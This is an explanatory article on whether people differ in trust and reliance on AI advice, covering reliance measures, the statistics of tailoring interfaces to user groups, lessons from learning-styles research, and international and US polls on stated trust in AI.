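# Whether trust in AI advice differs between people, and whether interfaces should be tailored to them

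## Trust, reliance and how each is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems advise people on medical images, loan applications and many everyday questions, and in most of these settings a person still makes the final decision. People differ in how they use the advice. Suppose two advisers in a university's student support office see the same second-year student's record and the same AI prediction that the student will drop out. One adviser accepts the prediction and assigns extra tutoring. The other looks at the exam results, thinks the student will manage, and sets it aside.

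Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) and human-computer interaction ask whether a person's age, expertise or attitude to technology predicts how they will use AI advice. They also ask whether, if so, interfaces should show different displays or warnings to different users. Both answers depend on whether people trust the system to different degrees or trust it equally but act differently.

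### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review written when automation mostly meant autopilots and industrial control, gives a widely used definition of trust. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, which in the case of advice means whether the person follows it.

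Lee and See related trust to reliance using a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust an automated controller and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People who are sure of their own answer also have less use for anyone else's. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who does not trust a bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Someone who generally trusts an adviser can also see that a particular recommendation is wrong and not follow it.

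Some researchers instead define trust as an intention. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Reliance is separate from trust under either definition.

People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after a navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit. In research on AI advice, the corresponding errors are over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

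Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, and "resolution" for how finely that trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A person can be well calibrated on average and still have poor resolution, trusting a system about as much on cases it handles badly as on those it handles well.

### Which parts of trust could differ between groups

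In a 2015 review of experiments, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divided trust in automation into three layers, which Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) summarise in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*. Dispositional trust is a person's stable tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the context, such as how risky the task is or how little time there is. Learned trust comes from experience of how a system performs.

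Dispositional trust is the obvious place to look for differences between groups. Zhang and colleagues, writing on automated vehicles, list culture, age and gender among its influences. Researchers try to measure dispositional trust with questionnaires on "propensity to trust", a person's general readiness to trust technology before knowing a particular system.

The other layers can also differ between groups, for other reasons. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, 2017) connects situational trust with features of the task and the automated system. A nurse on a busy night shift and a patient at home face different risks and time pressure, so someone comparing nurses with patients may mistake a difference in circumstances for a difference between the people. Learned trust will differ wherever experience has differed. If a speech recogniser made more mistakes with one accent,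 speakers with that accent would justifiably come to trust it less.

Only dispositional trust should carry over when a person moves from one system to another. A trait such as age might therefore predict reliance on one tool but not another, because of the situations or errors that older users encountered with the first.

### Measuring reliance

In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the participant as judge. Researchers need the first answer because a participant whose final answer matches the AI's may have been persuaded by the advice or may have thought the same from the start. Schemmer and colleagues add that it matters ethically whether someone gave up a correct answer because of bad advice or would have been wrong anyway.

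The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, leaving the four in which they disagree. If all three answers are the same, it is impossible to tell whether the participant relied on the AI or on themselves. If the participant abandons an answer that the AI confirmed, the change can hardly be called reliance.

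Suppose two users, A and B, each answer a long series of yes-or-no questions and disagree with the AI on 100 of them. For each user, the AI is right in 60 of these disagreements and the user is right in the other 40. User A switches to the AI's answer in 45 of the 60 cases where the AI is right and in 20 of the 40 where it is wrong. User B switches in 57 of the 60 and in 8 of the 40.

| Outcome of a disagreement | User A | User B |
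|---|---|---|
| AI right, user switches (correct AI reliance) | 45 | 57 |
| AI right, user keeps own answer (incorrect self-reliance) | 15 | 3 |
| AI wrong, user keeps own answer (correct self-reliance) | 20 | 32 |
| AI wrong, user switches (incorrect AI reliance) | 20 | 8 |

The common measures of reliance are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | all switches ÷ all disagreements | 65/100 = 65% | 65/100 = 65% |
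| Over-reliance | switches to wrong advice ÷ disagreements where the AI is wrong | 20/40 = 50% | 8/40 = 20% |
| Under-reliance | rejections of right advice ÷ disagreements where the AI is right | 15/60 = 25% | 3/60 = 5% |
| Relative AI reliance | correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance) | 45/60 = 75% | 57/60 = 95% |
| Relative self-reliance | correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance) | 20/40 = 50% | 32/40 = 80% |

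Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. With the denominators used here, relative AI reliance is 100% minus under-reliance, and relative self-reliance is 100% minus over-reliance.

A and B have the same switch rate, but B benefits far more from the advice. Before seeing it, each was right in 40 of the 100 disagreements. Afterwards, A was right in 65 and B in 89. Someone who always accepted the AI's answer would have been right in 60, so A's case-by-case judgement added only five correct answers.

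B's result is possible only if people can recognise the AI's mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern people can learn, from random errors, which do not. If all the errors were random, people would do best to follow the AI on every question whenever it was better than them on average, and recognising its mistakes would not be a skill that A could lack.

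Published figures for over-reliance should be compared with care, because researchers divide by different totals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and gives formulas that divide over-reliance and under-reliance by all disagreements. On that basis, A's over-reliance is 20% and B's is 8%. An over-reliance of 20% could therefore describe either user, depending on the denominator. Ten of the 22 experiments used an older approach that also includes cases where the person and the AI agreed at the outset. Under that approach, a participant who starts with a wrong answer, sees the same answer from the AI and keeps it counts as over-reliant. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme that classifies the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental.

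A single score that combines trials where the AI was right with trials where it was wrong can also mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice based on several kinds of data, reports that adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and by 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The overall gain came from trials where the AI was right, so it is not evidence that explanations helped participants spot errors.

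For numerical estimates, such as a price or a dose, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A person who first guesses 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 110 has moved a quarter of the way towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.25. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of one means they adopted it entirely. Like the switch rate, the weight doesn't measure whether people should have moved. Raees and Papangelis list it for only one of their 22 experiments, because most of the tasks asked participants to choose between fixed options.

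Asking for a first answer may itself change what people do. It is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before accepting advice, and Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that it reduced over-reliance. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The study put 298 people in the position of the two university advisers, with 15 student records and a simulated AI that was wrong about four of them. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and others saw it at once. Answering first raised the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by more than half. This conflict matters for measurement because most experiments on appropriate reliance collect a first answer, while many real products do not. A switch rate measured in the laboratory may therefore be partly a result of the procedure.

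All the measures that separate good reliance from bad also need a known right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* points out that personal and moral advice may not have one, and Raees and Papangelis raise the same difficulty for text from generative AI. In those areas, researchers can count how often people follow advice, but they cannot readily tell whether following it is over-reliance.

### What questionnaires leave out

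A trust questionnaire combines a person's ratings of how reliable or competent they find a system overall into one score. Even if this score tracked the switch rate perfectly, it would not distinguish users A and B, who both switch in 65 of 100 disagreements. They differ in which disagreements they switch in, and questions about the system in general cannot measure that.

In practice, questionnaire trust scores do not track behaviour closely either. Spillner and colleagues found that they had a correlation of only .25 with the rate at which participants agreed with the AI, and the same correlation with the switch rate, which means they account for about 6% of the variation between people in each measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425, or about 18% of the variation, between following AI advice and what it calls subjective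 reliance. This correlation may be higher because the subjective reliance scale covered intentions as well as beliefs about the system, and intentions are closer to behaviour.

Stated trust and reliance can also change by different amounts. Fike and colleagues reviewed six studies of AI advice under risk or conflicting information. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately exposed participants to AI errors, and in that study reliance fell less than stated trust. Six studies are a small base, and most did not measure reliance after an error.

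Spillner and colleagues found that participants who rated their own knowledge of the subject as low reported less trust in the AI, but there was no detectable difference in how they relied on it. From a survey alone, a designer might have concluded that novices needed a different interface to win their confidence, but the participants' behaviour did not support that conclusion.

Trust may still matter despite these weak correlations, because short experiments measure individual reliance poorly. Agreement rates in the university experiment had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points across participants. If every participant had the same 73% chance of accepting each of the 15 predictions, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points. That much noise weakens any correlation, so the correlation of .25 probably understates the link between a person's trust and their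 lasting tendency to rely on advice.

The problem is worse for over-reliance. With only four wrong predictions, a participant could score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If two people each had a 50% chance of accepting any wrong prediction, their scores would still differ by 50 percentage points or more about 29% of the time. To find out whether people differ consistently, researchers need many more trials per person, or repeated sessions, together with some record of who the people are. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers mostly measure one-off interactions, and they list personality traits among the measures of only two of the 22 experiments.

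## When differences between people justify different interfaces

Tailoring, which means giving different users different displays, disclosures or forms of assistance, makes decisions more accurate only if different interfaces are best for different people. Suppose a bank's newer loan officers trust an AI credit model less than its experienced officers do, and reject more of its correct recommendations. If fuller explanations would help both groups, the bank should show them to everyone rather than give the newer officers a separate interface.

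### How much accuracy tailoring can add

The gain from tailoring is a difference between two averages:

gain = (sum over groups of share × accuracy under that group's best interface) − (accuracy of the best single interface)

Accuracy here is the percentage of final decisions that people get right after seeing the AI's advice. If one interface is best for every group, tailoring interfaces to groups gives no gain in average accuracy over giving everyone that interface.

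In the bank, let interface A show the recommendation alone and interface B add an explanation. Half the officers are new and half are experienced. With these invented figures, B is best for both groups:

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Newer officers | 70 | 78 |
| Experienced officers | 80 | 82 |
| Average | 75 | 80 |

B is the best interface for both groups, so tailoring would not improve results, even though B adds 8 points for newer officers and only 2 for experienced ones. Statisticians call such a difference in effects an interaction effect. Here it means that explanations matter more to newer officers, but it gives the bank no reason to build two interfaces.

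Now suppose the explanations distract experienced officers, who score 84 with A and 80 with B:

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Newer officers | 70 | 78 |
| Experienced officers | 84 | 80 |
| Average | 77 | 79 |

The best single interface is B, with an average of 79. Giving B to newer officers and A to experienced ones yields an average of (78 + 84) ÷ 2 = 81, a gain of 2 points. When the best interface differs between groups like this, the pattern is called a crossover interaction.

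The 2-point gain from tailoring assumes that the bank sorts its officers perfectly. A newer officer who gets A by mistake loses 8 points of accuracy and an experienced officer who gets B by mistake loses 4, an average of 6. If the bank misclassifies a share e of each group, accuracy is therefore 81 − 6e. Tailoring is no better than giving everyone B if the bank misclassifies one officer in three, which lowers accuracy to 79, and it is worse if the bank misclassifies more. Because misclassifying a newer officer loses twice as many points, the bank should give B to anyone with more than a one-in-three chance of being a newer officer.

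The overall gain also depends on the size of the group. If only 10% of the officers were experienced, tailoring would raise the bank's overall accuracy by 0.4 points, although each experienced officer would still gain 4 points.

### What education research learned about matching

Psychologists faced the same problem in teaching. In *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, Cronbach (1975) recalled urging his colleagues in 1957 to combine experiments, which compare treatments, with the study of differences between individuals. The combined field would look for aptitude-treatment interactions, where the effect of a teaching method depends on the learner's abilities. By 1975, he described the field as flourishing.

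Its results were less impressive. Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008) recount in *Learning Styles* that Cronbach and Snow, in a 1977 review, found the early attempts not very successful, because the teaching was too brief and the methods inadequate. Later studies used better methods but disagreed with one another. Many tested the idea that able students learn more from loosely structured teaching while weaker students need close guidance. In one study of fourth-grade pupils learning fractions, this pattern appeared on the harder problems. Another, of 117 pupils learning fractions, found no interaction with ability. In a study of 146 ninth-grade students, the abler ones did better on multiple-choice questions after lectures, and the weaker ones did better after researching or debating the material, roughly the opposite of the prediction.

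Pashler and colleagues describe an experiment that tested something close to cognitive forcing. Callender and McDaniel put questions into a textbook chapter. Readers who have trouble forming a coherent picture of a text learned more of the material that the questions covered. Readers who form one easily learned no more of that material, and they remembered the rest of the chapter better without the questions. An interface that makes people stop and think about AI advice might likewise help some users and hinder others, though the experiment used a single chapter in a laboratory and its results still needed replication.

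Pashler and colleagues were mainly concerned with learning styles, the popular claim that "visual" and "verbal" learners, for example, need different instruction. They set out what an experiment must do to support the claim, and their conditions carry over directly to AI interfaces:

1. Sort users into groups by the trait in question.
2. Within each group, assign people at random to one of at least two interfaces.
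3. Give everyone the same test. For AI advice, that means the same cases with the same right and wrong recommendations.
4. Show that the interface with the highest accuracy for one group is not the one with the highest accuracy for the other.

The fourth condition rules out the bank's first set of figures, even if the statistical evidence for the interaction is strong. A crossover meets the condition even if the groups differ so much in ability that every member of one outscores every member of the other.

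Pashler and colleagues found only one learning-styles study that even potentially met these conditions, and they doubted it. Its researchers grouped 112 of 324 gifted students by their strongest ability, and the reported benefit of matched teaching appeared only after they dropped outlying scores for unspecified reasons. Several well-designed studies found no benefit from matching. Pashler and colleagues concluded that schools had no adequate basis for using learning-styles tests, but noted that many versions of the idea remained untested.

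People may not benefit more from the kind of help they prefer. In experiments by Massa and Mayer, students' answers to questionnaires predicted whether they would choose text or pictures for extra help with an electronics lesson, but students who received the kind they preferred did not learn more. Massa and Mayer also used nearly 20 measures of individual differences and found no group that needed a different kind of help. If AI users behave similarly, a survey asking which explanations they like could predict what they will click on, but not which display will improve their decisions.

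Pashler and colleagues concede in a footnote that a crossover isn't always necessary. If a method helps one group and has no effect on the other, it may be worth sorting people and offering it only to those who benefit. This could apply to an explanation that takes 30 seconds to read, since withholding it from people it doesn't help would save them time without changing their accuracy. But Pashler and colleagues consider a tailored method justified only if its benefits outweigh the resources needed to assess people and provide different versions.

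### Why experiments often miss interaction effects

A main effect is the average difference an interface makes across all users. Interactions are harder to estimate than main effects, and the statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in a blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), and a follow-up (2023).

Take an experiment with N people in two equal groups, where half of each group gets interface A and half gets B. Let σ be the standard deviation of people's scores within each of the four resulting cells. The main effect is the difference between two averages, each taken over N/2 people, so its standard error is

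√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is the difference between B's effect in one group and B's effect in the other. It involves four averages, each taken over N/4 people, and its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is thus twice the main effect's. If the interaction is also half as large, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's ratio. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so researchers need 4² = 16 times as many people to raise the interaction's ratio to the main effect's.

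A study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. The few interaction estimates that reach statistical significance are, on average, more than three times the true size. For a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* lists a total sample of 10,624 people to detect an interaction half that size, and 664 to detect an interaction of 0.6.

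The factor of 16 depends on the interaction being half the size of the main effect. Gelman considers this a reasonable starting point for a treatment whose effect is fairly stable, such as one that adds 25 points in one group and 15 in the other. If the effects are 30 and 10, the factor is 4, and if they are 40 and 0, it is 1. The general formula is (2 × main effect ÷ interaction)². For the bank's crossover, B has a main effect of 2 points and the interaction is 8 − (−4) = 12 points. The factor is therefore one-ninth, which means that a large crossover like this one is easier to detect than the small average effect it produces.

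Detecting an interaction does not establish a crossover, though. The bank also needs to know that experienced officers really do better with A, which is the smaller of the two group effects. If officers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points within each cell, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting each quantity would need these totals:

| Quantity to detect | Size in points | Officers needed |
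|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 12 | 87 |
| Advantage of B for newer officers | 8 | 98 |
| Advantage of A for experienced officers | 4 | 392 |
| Average advantage of B | 2 | 784 |

Few experiments on trust in automation are that large. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers and found an average of 72 participants in laboratory studies and 232 in online ones. Based on the bank's figures, an experiment with 232 people would probably detect the interaction but would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of confirming that experienced officers do better with A. Researchers can reduce the noise by having each person use both interfaces, but practice with one may affect performance on the other. About half of the surveyed papers made comparisons only between different people.

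Small samples also make researchers more prone to errors. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, researchers often claim an interaction because an effect is significant in one group but not in the other. With the bank's first set of figures, a modest experiment could easily find a significant benefit of 8 points for newer officers and no significant benefit for experienced ones. This result would not show that B fails to help experienced officers, or even that the two effects differ. The blog also describes researchers splitting their participants by one characteristic after another, including their fathers' age, until they find an interaction. Researchers studying AI advice have many characteristics to try, including age, gender, education, expertise and several personality scales.

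### What a system can tailor to

A designer who has found a crossover still needs a way to assign each user an interface. The assignment can be based on the user's group, a trait measured by questionnaire, the user's observed behaviour or the user's momentary state.

Tailoring by group, also called segmentation, needs only facts that an organisation often already has, such as job title or years of experience. Wischnewski and colleagues mention experience as a rough guide to who is likely to over-rely or under-rely on AI advice. People within a group differ, but if an experiment grouped people by the same facts, the average for each group already reflects those differences. People are then misclassified mainly because records are wrong or out of date.

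Questionnaires can measure traits such as need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment by Kraus and colleagues in which people high in need for cognition made more use of information about a system's reliability when deciding how much to trust it. This finding makes the trait a plausible basis for tailoring interfaces, but it doesn't establish which display gives those people the best results.

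The accuracy of a questionnaire is a serious constraint. Suppose that B is best for people whose reliance on AI is below the median, that A is best for those above it, and that the accuracies are those of the bank's crossover. The system sorts people by whether their questionnaire score is above or below the median. If scores and reliance are jointly normally distributed with correlation r, the share misclassified is

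e = 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of .25 between stated trust and the switch rate. At that correlation, the questionnaire would misclassify 42% of users, and tailoring would give an accuracy of 78.5, below the 79 from giving everyone B. Even allowing for the noise in short experiments, tailoring would improve accuracy only if the correlation were above .5, twice the measured one.

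Sorting users by their observed behaviour avoids the gap between what people say and what they do, but it takes time. Suppose one group of users accepts 60% of wrong recommendations and the other 40%, and the system sorts them by whether they accepted at least two of the first three wrong ones. It would misclassify 35% of users, which is again worse than not tailoring in the bank example. After 11 wrong recommendations, it would still misclassify about 25%, and tailoring would gain only half a point. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a user would need to see about 55 cases to encounter 11 errors. The system must also find out which recommendations were wrong and allow for regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme early scores to score closer to average later.

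A person's state, such as their fatigue or workload, changes from moment to moment. Wischnewski and colleagues report a study in which a higher workload led people to rely more on a system. An interface could ask for an extra check when a user is busy, although this would add to their work. Detecting such states is difficult, and only a few of the surveyed studies used physiological measures such as eye-tracking or recordings of brain activity.

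Wischnewski and colleagues draw a related distinction between static and adaptive calibration of trust. Static calibration gives every user the same information, such as a statement of the system's reliability before they start. In adaptive calibration, the system estimates whether a particular user is likely to be relying on it too much or too little, and responds accordingly. It can do this before use, based on the user's level of experience, or during use. In an experiment by Okamura and Yamada, for example, a cue appeared when people relied on the system while its accuracy was low, or did not rely on it while its accuracy was high. These participants outperformed others who saw performance information continuously. The same rule applied to everyone, so the experiment supports timing warnings to users' behaviour but does not show that different kinds of people need different warnings.

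The support a person needs may also depend on the case. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested software that learns from each user's mistakes when to offer a model's prediction, the consensus of other people, or nothing. In simulations of an image task based on real participants' answers, the best fixed form of support produced an error rate 27 percentage points above the optimum. A policy that varied support by image but was the same for every user reduced this gap to 15 points, and the best personalised policy reduced it to 8. Most of the improvement therefore came from matching support to the image, which required no information about the individual user. Ordinary tasks may show smaller gains, because the researchers corrupted some of the images to make the best support vary between types of animal.

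Bhatt and colleagues then tested the software with 80 people. On the image task, the better of their two learning methods again produced fewer errors than any fixed or common policy, although each version had only five users. On written questions in four subjects, most people did better with a language model's answers throughout. Personalised support did no better than always showing those answers, as the gain formula predicts when one form of support is best for nearly everyone.

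### Alternatives to tailoring

A single better interface may achieve more than two tailored ones. In the bank's crossover, any new design that averaged more than 81 across all officers would beat perfect tailoring, and the bank would not have to classify anyone. For example, a shorter version of the explanation might still help newer officers without distracting experienced ones. Wischnewski and colleagues found examples of such general improvements, including a study in which continually updated information about reliability calibrated trust better than a fixed statement did.

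Training, which changes the user rather than the interface, makes most sense where groups differ because one of them lacks knowledge it could acquire. In an experiment by Khastgir and colleagues, people who learned about an automated vehicle's capabilities and limits before using it had fewer accidents when its capabilities were low. But Leichtmann and colleagues found that teaching people how a system works helped less than giving them explanations during use.

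Some organisations can choose who supervises an AI system instead of tailoring its interface. If the bank assigned every loan to its experienced officers and gave them interface A, accuracy would be 84, 3 points higher than tailoring achieves with the whole staff. But half the officers would have to handle all the loans, and the added workload might change how they use the advice. Newer officers would also have fewer chances to gain experience. A company that offers an AI assistant to the public cannot choose its users this way.

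## Surveys of who says they trust AI

Opinion polls show wide gaps in stated trust in AI between countries and income groups, and narrower ones between young and old or men and women. The size of a gap, and sometimes which group reports more trust, depends on the question.

### How much stated trust differs

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 adults online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The accounting firm KPMG partly funded the University of Melbourne study. Participants answered the question "How willing are you to trust AI?" on a seven-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". Trust here covered both relying on an AI system's output and sharing information with it. Overall, 46% of people were at least somewhat willing, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither.

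A newer American poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), included a question closer to AI advice. Interviewers telephoned 1,397 US adults in March 2026 and asked how much of the time they thought they could trust information generated by AI. Only 21% answered "most of the time" or "almost all of the time".

The table shows the percentage of each group who gave a trusting answer, with the gap in percentage points.

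| Comparison | Gillespie and colleagues, 47 countries | Quinnipiac University, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least trusting country | Nigeria 79, Finland 25 (gap 54) | – |
| Emerging and advanced economies | 57 and 39 (gap 18) | – |
| Highest and lowest income group | 69 and 32 (gap 37) | 32 and 18 (gap 14) |
| AI training and none | 60 and 37 (gap 23) | – |
| Degree and no degree | 52 and 39 (gap 13) | 22 and 19 (gap 3) |
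| Younger and older | 18–34: 51; 55 and over: 38 (gap 13) | Born 1997–2008: 26; born 1946–1964: 15 (gap 11) |
| Men and women | No meaningful difference | 24 and 17 (gap 7) |

The gap between Nigeria and Finland is the largest, partly because it compares the two extremes of 47 countries. The countries' percentages have a standard deviation of about 12 points. Dividing the variance between countries by the total variance of a yes-or-no answer gives 0.12² ÷ (0.46 × 0.54), or about 0.06. Country therefore accounts for only about 6% of the variation in whether people say they are willing to trust AI.

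The income gap in the international study also compares only the highest and lowest income groups, leaving out the 72% of respondents in the middle group. In the American poll, trust did not rise steadily with income. In households earning $100,000 to $200,000, 14% of people gave a trusting answer, a smaller share than in households earning under $50,000. Each bracket contains only part of the sample, so some of this unevenness may be due to chance.

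The size of the education gap in trust depends on which answers are compared. In one poll, American graduates were only 3 points more likely than non-graduates to trust AI most of the time, but 13 points less likely to say they could "hardly ever" trust it (19% compared with 32%).

The two studies have different results on gender. The 7-point gap in the American poll has a margin of error of roughly 5 points, so it is probably real but could be small. Gillespie and colleagues report only differences that are statistically significant and large enough to matter, and combining 47 countries could hide gaps that run in opposite directions.

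Membership in any of these groups is a poor guide to whether a particular person is willing to trust AI. A designer who assumed that everyone aged 18 to 34 was willing to trust AI, and that nobody aged 55 or over was, would be wrong about 49% of the younger group and 38% of the older group.

### Trusting an answer and expecting harm

Many polls measure views of AI's effect on society instead of trust in its output, and the age gap in those views reverses. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. Among adults under 30, 66% used chatbots and 48% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. Among those aged 65 and over, 23% used chatbots and 35% expected a negative effect. The older group was also more likely to be unsure (21% compared with 8%).

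In the Quinnipiac poll, the youngest adults were the most likely to trust information from AI, but also the most likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, at 81% compared with 66% of baby boomers (people born from 1946 to 1964). Someone can trust a chatbot to explain a contract and still expect chatbots to put lawyers out of work. A designer who read only the Pew results might wrongly expect young users to be the most likely to reject AI advice.

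In the United States, at least, women trust AI less than men do and are more pessimistic about how it will affect them. Gottfried and colleagues found that 17% of women and 29% of men expected AI to affect them personally for the better, while 33% of women and 27% of men expected the effect to be for the worse.

### Whether prior use explains the gaps

Younger people use AI more, and people who use AI more tend to trust it more. Gillespie and colleagues found that 84% of people aged 18 to 34 used AI tools at least every few months, compared with 44% of those aged 55 and over. The correlation between trust and use was .48.

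A rough calculation suggests that differences in use could explain the whole age gap in trust. If trust and frequency of use are jointly normally distributed, a correlation of .48 implies that regular users are about 32 percentage points more likely than other people to say they are willing to trust AI. The 40-point difference in use between the age groups would then produce a trust gap of 0.40 × 32, or about 13 points, which matches the observed gap.

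The estimate is probably too high, because regular users also tend to have higher incomes and to live in emerging economies, and both are associated with higher trust. The correlation also doesn't show whether using AI makes people trust it or the reverse.

Changes over time count against the simplest version of the first explanation. Gillespie and colleagues compared surveys from 2022 and 2024 in 17 countries. The share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. The researchers suggest that people learned about AI's limitations by using it. They surveyed different people each time, so they could not check whether trust fell most among those who had started using AI.

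Self-rated knowledge, a rough stand-in for experience, explains less of the American age gap. In the Quinnipiac poll, 25% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI gave a trusting answer, as did 26% of those who knew a good amount, 19% of those who knew some and 12% of those who knew hardly anything. To see what gap knowledge alone would produce, these rates can be applied to each generation's mix of knowledge levels:

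expected trust in a group = sum over knowledge levels of (share of the group at that level × trust at that level)

This gives expected figures of 23% for the youngest generation and 19% for baby boomers, so self-rated knowledge would account for 3 or 4 points of the 11-point gap between them. The expected figures for men and women are 21% and 20%, so knowledge explains very little of the gender gap.

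Differences in chatbot use do not explain much of the gender gap in expectations either. In 2024, American men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots. By February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 50% of men and 47% of women used them, but the gap in expectations remained. Men still use chatbots more often, with 27% using them daily compared with 20% of women. Results also depend on what counts as use. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) asked about AI in general and found that men's lead in personal use was 9 points in November 2025, down from 12 in April.

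The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026. Among heavy users of AI, 29% expected it to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 14% of light users. At that rate, the 7-point difference in daily use would create a gap of about 1 point in positive expectations, whereas Gottfried and colleagues found an 11-point gap between the shares of men and women who expected AI to be good for society.

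Accounting for AI use widens the age gap in expectations. If the Annenberg respondents' views had depended only on how much they used AI, about 38% of adults under 30 and 42% of those aged 65 and over would have expected a negative effect, but the actual figures were 47% and 30%. Young people were more pessimistic despite using AI more, so unfamiliarity can't explain their pessimism.

### What people have in mind when they answer

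The word "AI" covers very different products, so Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to questions about AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, generative AI or AI in general. Willingness to trust was 52% for healthcare and 42% for hiring and promotion. The choice of product alone produced this 10-point gap, which is nearly as large as the gap between the youngest and oldest age groups.

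When pollsters ask about AI without naming a product, respondents decide for themselves which product to think of. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten mentioned chatbots, and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. In the full results from Pew Research Center (2026), 2% named virtual assistants and fewer than 0.5% named driverless cars.

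If these associations differ between groups, the groups may report different levels of trust because they are judging different things. For example, two-thirds of Americans under 30 had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with a fifth of those aged 65 and over, so the younger group may more often have had a chatbot in mind. Gillespie and colleagues reduced this problem by asking everyone about the same described system, although people still bring different experiences to the description.

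### Comparing answers across countries

Even when people judge the same product, they may use the answer scale differently. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, others avoid the ends of a scale, and these habits can vary between countries. Survey researchers often represent an answer as

answer = a + b × trust + error

where *a* is the answer a person would typically give at a fixed baseline level of trust, and *b* is how much the answer rises as trust rises. Averages from two countries are comparable only if *a* and *b* are the same in both, a condition called scalar invariance. If people in one country habitually choose lower answers, their *a* is lower, and the country will appear less trusting even if its people trust AI just as much.

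Small differences in answering habits can matter. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice, average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0 on the seven-point scale, and the share of people counted as willing fell by 9 percentage points. So if people in one country habitually gave answers 0.3 points higher than people in another, that could create a gap of about 9 percentage points between the two countries. The habitual difference would have to be about 0.6 points to produce the whole gap of 18 percentage points between emerging and advanced economies.

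The researchers had professional translators put the questions into each language and others translate them back into English. This catches differences in wording but not differences in how people use the scale. One way to check for those is to have people in every country rate the same fictional AI system. Researchers can then use any differences in these ratings to estimate how much of the gap between countries comes from answering habits.

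In emerging economies, 82% of people felt optimistic about AI, compared with 61% in advanced economies, but only 56% felt worried, compared with 64%. A habit of agreeing would make people in emerging economies report more of every emotion, including worry, so it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Answering habits could still exaggerate the difference in trust.

The samples are another difficulty. Gillespie and colleagues matched most of their national samples to the population by age, gender and region, but an online survey excludes people without internet access, who are more common in some countries than in others. Half of all respondents had a university education. However, the gap between emerging and advanced economies remained after the researchers controlled for age and education.

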